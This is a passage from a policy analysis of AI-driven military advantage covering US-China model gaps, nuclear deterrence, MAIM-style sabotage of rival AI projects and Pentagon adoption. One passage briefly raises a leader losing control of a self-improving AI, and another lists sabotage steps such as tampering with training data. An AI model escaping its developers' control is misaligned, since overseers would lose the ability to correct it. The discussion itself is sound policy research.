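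METR's tasks are also mostly software work with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff found none of them useful. A commander's decisions are more like designing evaluations than like programming, because it can take months to find out whether a plan was good, and the enemy is trying to mislead the planner. The ratio also leaves out how many copies of a model each side can run and how many missiles, ships and trained people it has.

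### A rival that is only slightly behind

A rival a few months behind the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would have something close to it too. Most descriptions of a decisive advantage instead compare armed forces that have a future AI with armed forces that don't. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, write that the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Spanish conquerors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

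Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state at level 30 might well dominate a state at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. They think a decisive advantage probably requires a very large lead, which is hard to get. Pushing the frontier forward may take more resources than catching up with it, especially when the follower can use distillation.

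Supporters of the decisive case can reply that self-improving AI would stretch a gap of one level into a gap of fifteen. This is possible if the leader moves faster than its rival for long enough. Suppose the leader starts seven months ahead and the rival progresses at half its pace. Over the next year the rival makes as much progress as the leader makes in six months, so it ends up 13 months behind. The ratio of task lengths rises from 3.8 to about 12. If both sides progress at the same pace, the ratio doesn't grow, however fast that pace is.

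Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a runaway process would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a state gains no strategic advantage from AI it doesn't control. This is a good reason not to start one but a weaker reason to think nobody could succeed, and a rival would have cause to fear the attempt either way. The disagreement is mostly about whether one country can keep a much faster pace than another for a year or more, which an assessment of a single company cannot show.

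### Nuclear forces that are hard to find

To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to destroy the other side's weapons before it could use them or stop nearly all of them on the way. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that AI is unlikely to make either possible in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

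A disarming attack would have to find and hit several submarines at once, as well as mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warhead stores. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse the attack under real conditions. Fearon cannot see how any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can also add decoys, or choose between plans by tossing a coin, since no AI can predict the result.

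A near-perfect defence looks even harder to him. Some missiles can change course in flight, and decoys are cheap. Warheads also don't have to travel by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defences. If AI made the oceans transparent, countries could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow. A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

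North Korea shows how little a country needs to deter a much stronger one. Its population is 2 per cent of China's and its economy is tiny. American superiority in warheads, tanks and soldiers has not made an invasion safe or led the Kim government to give up its weapons.

The best reply is that new submarines and launchers take years to build, while an AI that improves every few months might find a weakness sooner. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against current forces, and that the rush to repair them would be dangerous. His conclusion also applies only to "well-postured" forces, which a country with few submarines and most of its missiles in known silos doesn't have. Even so, a leader who wanted to strike would have to trust, without a test, that the AI had found every submarine, when a single one it missed could destroy several cities.

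A decisive advantage over a major nuclear power looks unlikely, even with much better AI, but smaller advantages remain possible. Fearon thinks the first state to make good use of AI on the battlefield might seize or hold disputed territory. His example is China disabling American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win. A government that trusted its AI might accept more risk.

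### Factories and stolen models

Fearon points out that even if an AI designed a brilliant drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of details and train a force to use the drones, and they would disagree with one another at every stage. Gilli and Gilli's history of stealth aircraft suggests how long this can take even when the designs already exist. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do much of the work, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that robots will be ready soon, since robotics has progressed more slowly than the rest of AI.

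Cyber weapons mostly avoid this problem because software doesn't need a factory, so Mitre's million programmers are a more believable source of sudden advantage than thousands of interceptors for every missile. But governments keep much of their nuclear control systems disconnected from outside networks and could isolate them further, so a cyber advantage is more likely to bring something like subnuclear dominance than a strategic monopoly.

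A rival could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would reliably stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. People who study the question generally place AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. While companies remain at level two or three, a competent thief could erase a long lead in one operation.

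The thief would still need chips and skilled engineers. If the leader had ten times the thief's computing power, it could run about ten times as many copies of the same model. Theft would therefore remove the leader's advantage in model quality but not in the number of copies it could run. AI may also help companies find and fix the weaknesses that thieves use, although it will help thieves too.

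### Sabotage before the gap opens

A government that expects its rival to gain complete dominance has a strong reason to act first. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a system of deterrence based on this incentive. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state warns the others that it will disable any AI project aimed at dominance, so no state has much to gain from starting one.

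Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating actions a state could take against a rival's AI project, beginning with spying. It could then secretly tamper with the training data or make chips fail more often, which might pass for bad luck because training runs are unpredictable. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The leading state could try to bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long and hackers could still get in.

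*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage already deters the major AI powers from bidding for dominance, and that governments should make this situation safer. It recommends that rivals agree on what each step of escalation means, and that companies build data centres far from cities. It also recommends inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules, which would help states tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service.

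If the theory is right, the closer a state gets to a decisive lead, the more reason its rivals have to stop it, which undermines the strongest version of the first-mover claim.

Critics doubt that the threat would be clear or reliable enough:

- **Each side has to see and reach the other's projects.** Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that the standoff is stable only under this condition. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival state's saboteurs in.
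- **Progress doesn't all happen in large data centres.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that chips and methods keep improving elsewhere. At some point a state could do dangerous work without a huge site that others can attack, so sabotage would buy time at best.
- **Governments have to share certain beliefs.** Deterrence fails if one government doesn't realise that others regard its project as a mortal threat. A government could also attack because it wrongly believed in a secret project.
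- **The milder forms of sabotage may stop working.** Cyberattacks have rarely had much effect in recent wars, and AI companies will probably improve their defences. If only missiles are left, deterring an AI project means risking a nuclear war.

The theory is also hard to test. American companies openly discuss how far they have automated AI research, which ought to alarm any rival that believes a lead can be decisive. But a rival that does not visibly react may doubt that a lead is decisive, or it may already be sabotaging the companies in secret.

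Governments' beliefs about AI could matter more than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, warns that leaders might launch a preventive attack because they feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically infeasible.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, a more complete lead than any AI developer has today.

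The monopoly did bring some benefits. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped end the war with Japan, though the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet Union's entry into the war the same week. The United States could also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947 and still sign a treaty in 1949 that committed it to defending Western Europe, which the Soviet army never attacked.

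But Washington couldn't dictate terms to Moscow. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June it blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but it was an airlift of food and coal that kept the city going until Stalin lifted the blockade the following May.

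The monopoly also ended sooner than American intelligence expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the next month. Their device closely followed the American plutonium bomb, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow.

The American atomic monopoly gave less advantage than expected partly because the United States produced few bombs at first. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that it had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. During such an attack, the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe.

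American leaders were also unwilling to start a war while they still had the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. No American government adopted the idea.

Historians disagree about how much the American nuclear monopoly influenced Stalin. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that American leaders used the bomb partly to intimidate Moscow and expected concessions. David Holloway, drawing on Soviet sources in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that the bomb made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look frightened. Others believe that without the American bomb he would have pushed harder in Berlin and elsewhere. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe what he would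 have done, and if he hid his fear on purpose, the evidence of what he said and did may be misleading.

Unlike the atomic bomb, AI already speeds up work on its successors, so a lead in AI might grow in a way that the American nuclear lead did not. But the United States could not impose its will even when its rival had no nuclear weapons, and a state that led in AI today would face rivals that can destroy its cities.

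## How large the lead is and how long it lasts

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years. The American lead over China in AI models is much shorter, and estimates published in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to 12 months.

### Counting the months

The research group Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. It combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

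The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests models itself. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from school exams. Each AI model is a student with some level of ability, each task is a question with some level of difficulty, and

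chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. The American model closest in ability to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

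### Why the estimates disagree

In DeepSeek's own tests, the same model matched American models that were only two months old. Some of CAISI's results show how both figures are possible.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing known software faults) | 81% | 74% |
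| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, unpublished) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

A test can't show much of a gap when both models score close to 100 per cent. The large gaps are on harder tests, two of which developers could not easily have trained for. But the gap is just as wide on the hacking challenges, which are public, so test secrecy is only part of the explanation. CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up.

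Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between the United States and China "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent on a leaderboard of user preferences. On such leaderboards, people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them, and their votes become ratings. If the ratings are around 1,500, as is typical, a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the higher-rated model roughly 56 per cent of the time. The votes can help a company choose a chatbot, but they are weak evidence of who is ahead on difficult work because most people's questions are easy for any leading model. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, similarly put the gap at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". Converting such percentages into months requires knowing how fast the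 scores rise.

A developer can be four months behind the leader and still have to make up progress that recently took more than eight months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January 2026. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by about eight points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The lag in months is shorter because the best models' scores hardly rose between August and mid-November 2025, then rose quickly.

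### Kimi K3 and the second half of 2026

The debate intensified on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to a summary of his report in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

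In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared the Chinese model K3 with American models on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, using a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated. Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of the weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to do a job in several steps. Epoch's index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results, and it includes advanced mathematics, where K3 scored below a seven-month-old American model.

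In Moonshot's own published results, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. None of the benchmarks tested cyber skills, which matter more to security than most of the skills they did test. Within a week, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested cyber skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked them to build working attacks. The best American models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, and K3 in none.

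The testers also tried K3 on a simulated company network, in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. This is close to the previous section's hypothetical case, a 20-hour job that the leader's model can often do and the rival's usually can't. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the testers called their results preliminary.

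Even so, Chinese models have been gaining in this field. UK AISI put open models four to seven months behind in cyber, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that an open-weight Chinese model released in June matched an American model from February in cyber and one from December overall, implying gaps of about four and six months. The overall gap is not strictly comparable with April's eight months, because CAISI no longer tested models on the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek had done badly.

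In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind and guessed six. He added that the lag was fewer months than before, but that each month now mattered more because progress had sped up.

A 2026 CNAS report put the lead over China at three to 12 months and said that China was catching up fast, according to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). In September, the Associated Press headline *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap* (2026) still described China as catching up. By late November the forecasts had reversed, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months.

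Part of that swing may come from when the gap is measured. A follower's measured lag is smallest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a month every month until its next release. If no Chinese developer had improved on K3 after July, the gap on Epoch's index would have grown to between nine and ten months by early December. Other Chinese models came out in the autumn, so the true figure could be lower.

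| Estimate | Basis | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Combined index | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and cyber | About 6 and 4 months (implied by release dates) |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
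| CNAS, 2026, as translated by 虎嗅网 | Think-tank report | 3 to 12 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Forecast | Up to 9 months |

The harder tests suggest that the American lead in the second half of 2026 was between four and nine months. Estimates of a few weeks rely on tests that suit Chinese models or that no longer separate the best models from the rest.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

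All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and developers have stronger ones that they haven't released. The adjustment is simple in principle:

actual lead = public lead + time the leader holds its model back − time the rival holds its model back.

The date on which the United States reached a given level of AI ability depends on whose access counts. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected partners got it on 7 April, and Fable 5, which has about the same score on Epoch's index, reached the public in June. Counting from public release instead of employee access can therefore move the date by three and a half months, which is half of Epoch's average gap.

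The leader probably holds back more of its models' capability than the rival does. American companies test more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thinks could add a month, and in mid-2026 they were cautious about releasing models with strong cyber skills. Chinese developers want attention and customers, and have less computing power to spare for models they don't sell. This is guesswork, and a secret model in a Chinese laboratory would push the estimate the other way. Holding a model back can lengthen a lead as well as hide it, because rivals can't learn from the model's answers.

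### How a lead erodes

For years, AI methods spread mainly through published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and anyone could build on it. Leading American companies now keep most of their best methods secret, but they can't hide that a method works, and knowing that saves followers a great deal of effort. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before it answered, without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek released a similar model four months later and published its training method.

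American companies publish weaker models than they sell, which limits how much open-weight models erode the American lead over China. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model two days before GPT-5, and it scored about ten points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open, so they mostly shorten the lead that both countries have over everyone else. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI warned cyber defenders they have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards.

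**Distillation**, or training on a stronger model's answers, works even when the stronger model is closed. A developer can also use the stronger model to grade the work of the model it is training. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

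In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. They have a point, since developers everywhere use it and it is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models with it. These details come from Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), an investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

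The best evidence of distillation's importance comes from American companies' efforts to make it harder. The Chinese developer Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That suggests a delay of months at one company, not that Chinese developers depend entirely on answers from American models. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month.

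A rival that stole a finished model would erase the lead in quality at once, but smaller thefts are easier to document. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

**Hiring** is legal and harder to stop. If building the next model depends on tacit knowledge, as Gilli and Gilli's argument implies, an experienced researcher takes some of it to a new employer. In 2025, for example, Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. China also trains many excellent researchers, whom even Anthropic calls world-class, so its developers need to hire from foreign labs less than developers in a country with few specialists would.

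**Smuggled and rented chips** have given Chinese developers some of the computing power that export controls were supposed to deny them. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting was simpler because American law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

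### What keeps the leader ahead

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of its best AI chips and the machines for making them. Anthropic's 2028 paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies smuggle, rent or buy with a licence. Another study cited in the paper found that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls, a policy Anthropic supports.

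Whatever the exact ratio, the United States has had a very large advantage in chips, yet its lead in AI has so far been less than a year. Distillation and rented chips partly explain this, and Chinese developers have also learned to use computing power more efficiently. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. Anthropic argues that efficiency can't replace chips, because finding better methods also takes chips.

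On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department blocked much of Chinese companies' rented access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Its new rule requires licences for access to large amounts of that computing power. Sources told The Business Times that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. They also said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

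The effect of slower releases is easy to work out. If a developer is L months behind on the day it releases a model, and it releases one every I months, its average lag is

L + I/2.

A company that is five months behind at each release is eight months behind on average if it releases a model every six months, and 11 months behind if it releases one every 12 months. This assumes that releasing less often doesn't put the company further behind on release day, so it may understate the added lag.

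China is partly protected against delays at a single company because another may release a model instead. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, against three at the American frontier. But a rule that limits computing power for all of them weakens this protection. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes an industry losing chips and access to American models at the same time.

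AI that speeds up AI research should help whoever has the best models and the most chips, and scaling01's trend lines are consistent with this. Anthropic's scores on Epoch's index were rising by 18 points a year, or 25 if an estimated score for Mythos Preview is included, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. OpenAI's were also rising by only 14, so the pattern reflects one company more than one country. Anthropic says Chinese developers also use American models in their own research. As long as they can, they share some of the acceleration.

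#### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Opponents of the controls argue that they force China to build the industry it lacks. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei revenue, engineers' attention and customers who report faults. There is some evidence for this in LongCat 2.0, a model that the food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026 and trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within the month it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Usage reflects price as well as quality, but LongCat shows that a Chinese company can train a competitive product without Nvidia.

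Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls, under programmes such as Made in China 2025. It adds that China still can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and has no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Anthropic gains commercially from the controls, but the physical obstacles it lists are real. Huawei's falling share is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huawei's output can grow while its share falls. If Nvidia's output tripled in a year while Huawei's fell from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's, Huawei would still have produced half as much again as the year before.

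Both sides could be right over different periods. The export controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers now, but they probably also end China's need for American chips sooner. That tradeoff looks good if the next two or three years will settle the contest, and worse if AI spreads over decades, as Ding's theory of general-purpose technologies implies.

### How long a lead lasts

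Most estimates of the lead measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A government that wants to use a new capability before its rival has it needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two figures are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace along the same path.

In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's K3 trailed Mythos Preview by about five and a half points on Epoch's index. At its pace of 14 points a year, Moonshot would close that gap in about five months, in December 2026, eight or nine months after Mythos Preview came out. The trend for Chinese models as a group gives a date of March 2027, 11 months after the release. Both dates rest on estimated scores. By early November, almost seven months after the release, some people were arguing that no Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview. If they were right,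 the delay was still within scaling01's forecast and did not yet show that the lead was growing.

The first-mover claim assumes that the lead lasts long enough to use. The United States has held first place on Epoch's index since 2023, but Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4 and probably need less than a year to pass most later models. A lead can therefore stay at seven months for a decade while no single advantage lasts more than a year. The leading state has to keep replacing the capabilities its rival copies, and each new capability helps only if the state can use it before the rival catches up.

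Anthropic hopes for a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The low end of that range would be close to the largest gap Epoch has recorded, and the high end would be well beyond it. Achieving such a lead would require Washington to deny Chinese developers access to rented chips and American models for long enough to matter. As of December 2026, the rule on overseas data centres was less than three weeks old.

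## Turning a better model into military capability

The American lead in AI models in late 2026 was probably between four and nine months, and some of that time passes before a new model is useful to the armed forces. The delay depends on the task. Hackers can start working with a better model within days, but a drone that chooses its own targets needs parts, tests, trained crews and a plan for fighting with it, which can take years.

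National security leaders interviewed for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to someone who sits down to a feast with their jaw wired shut. Pruet and colleagues estimated that American AI chips could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. Yet in February 2026 they thought this output had not changed the basis of national power, either because the models weren't good enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them. OpenAI sells models, so it has little reason to understate what they can do.

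### From a model to a fielded system

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes eight barriers between a working technology and a force that fights with it. Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, uses the autonomous drone as his main example. It is one of the hardest cases, but most of the barriers apply to software too.

One barrier is a lack of usable data, and a better model can't make up for data that was never recorded. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, which supplies AI to Army programmes, said the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. An official working on AI for the surface fleet said the Navy captured only a tiny share of the data its warships produced.

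American forces also hold unclassified, secret and top-secret information on separate networks, and a model needs security approval for each. The approved version may do much less than the commercial one. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed official said that work that takes 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude on a home computer would take four hours on government systems. The official could not build AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, on the military portal or connect the model to email. Other staff had built 100,000 agents on the same portal by April, so this official's experience may not be typical.

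Testing takes longer still. American law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. The Navy ordered an unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, in 2012 and flew it the next year, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Testing frontier models is harder because developers replace them every few months. After a six-month test, the military could approve a model that its developer has already replaced.

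Procurement problems held back the Replicator programme, which the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblade drones that cost about $100,000 each. Two officials told Steckler that bureaucracy was a large part of the reason for the shortfall. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its explosive.

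Even a force that has the equipment may not want to use it. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which it treated as extra eyes for the pilots, much as the Royal Navy had treated carriers as spotters for battleships. The Shadow could not keep up with the Apache in bad weather, and some units left their drones behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because of doubts about relying on it in combat. The decision was reasonable, since there was no training or doctrine (an agreed way of fighting) for the new system.

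Governments can shorten these delays when they are under enough pressure. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system and can now do it in two weeks. The small American firm SpektreWorks won a contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, in summer 2025, and American forces were using it against Iran less than a year later. SpektreWorks had copied the design from Iran's Shahed drone, so the world's strongest military was quickly adopting a type of weapon that a weaker state had fielded first.

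### "Speed wins"

The Trump administration has tried to remove many of these delays by order. On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum adopting an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told officials that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how reliably a system does what people intend.

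He ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Anyone who refused the office's request for data would have to justify the refusal within seven days. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement that was not in statute, meaning a law passed by Congress. Seven "pace-setting projects" would show what the new approach could do:

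- **Swarm Forge** brings elite units and technology firms together to test ways of fighting with and against AI.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- **Ender's Foundry** builds simulations of combat against enemies that use AI.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years".
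- **Project Grant** aims to replace fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure".
- **GenAI.mil** is a portal that offers commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff.
- **Enterprise Agents** develops agents for office work.

The board can remove a good deal of paperwork, but the law requires field tests of weapons, and Congress controls the budget. Even with a waiver, crews still need training and captains still need to gain confidence in an untried system. The strategy deals best with delays in approving software and sharing data, so it should help most with tools that run on computers the forces already own.

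### What had arrived by late 2026

Each of the seven projects was due to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July. The Pentagon missed that deadline and said nothing about their status, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The Pentagon had announced the launch of Agent Network only in late June, according to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026).

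Outsiders then found it harder to follow progress. In autumn the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and removed the office's priorities and structure from its website. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that spokespeople would not confirm who ran the office's best-known programme. Some projects may therefore have delivered more than the public record shows.

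The clearest success is GenAI.mil. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of Trump's second term. By September 2026, 1.7 million had used the portal, half a million of them almost daily, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A headline from a day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), is hard to reconcile with that figure, so the count is approximate. Most of the use is office work on unclassified systems, and officials were still planning to spread frontier models more widely across the secret and top-secret networks. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was worried about a shortage of computing power, even though American companies have far more of it than anyone else.

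The Pentagon took much longer than 30 days to add a second supplier. When it opened its GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said ChatGPT would soon follow. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). That was almost nine months after the launch, longer than the average American lead over China in models, which is seven months.

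Replacing a model in a system that already works seems to be quicker. Around the end of February, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the company. By 10 September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other suppliers, and it had finished moving the most important targeting system months earlier.

The models are more useful for some tasks than others. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said AI had "really earned its place" in recognising targets. But he said automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). METR's tests showed a similar gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them.

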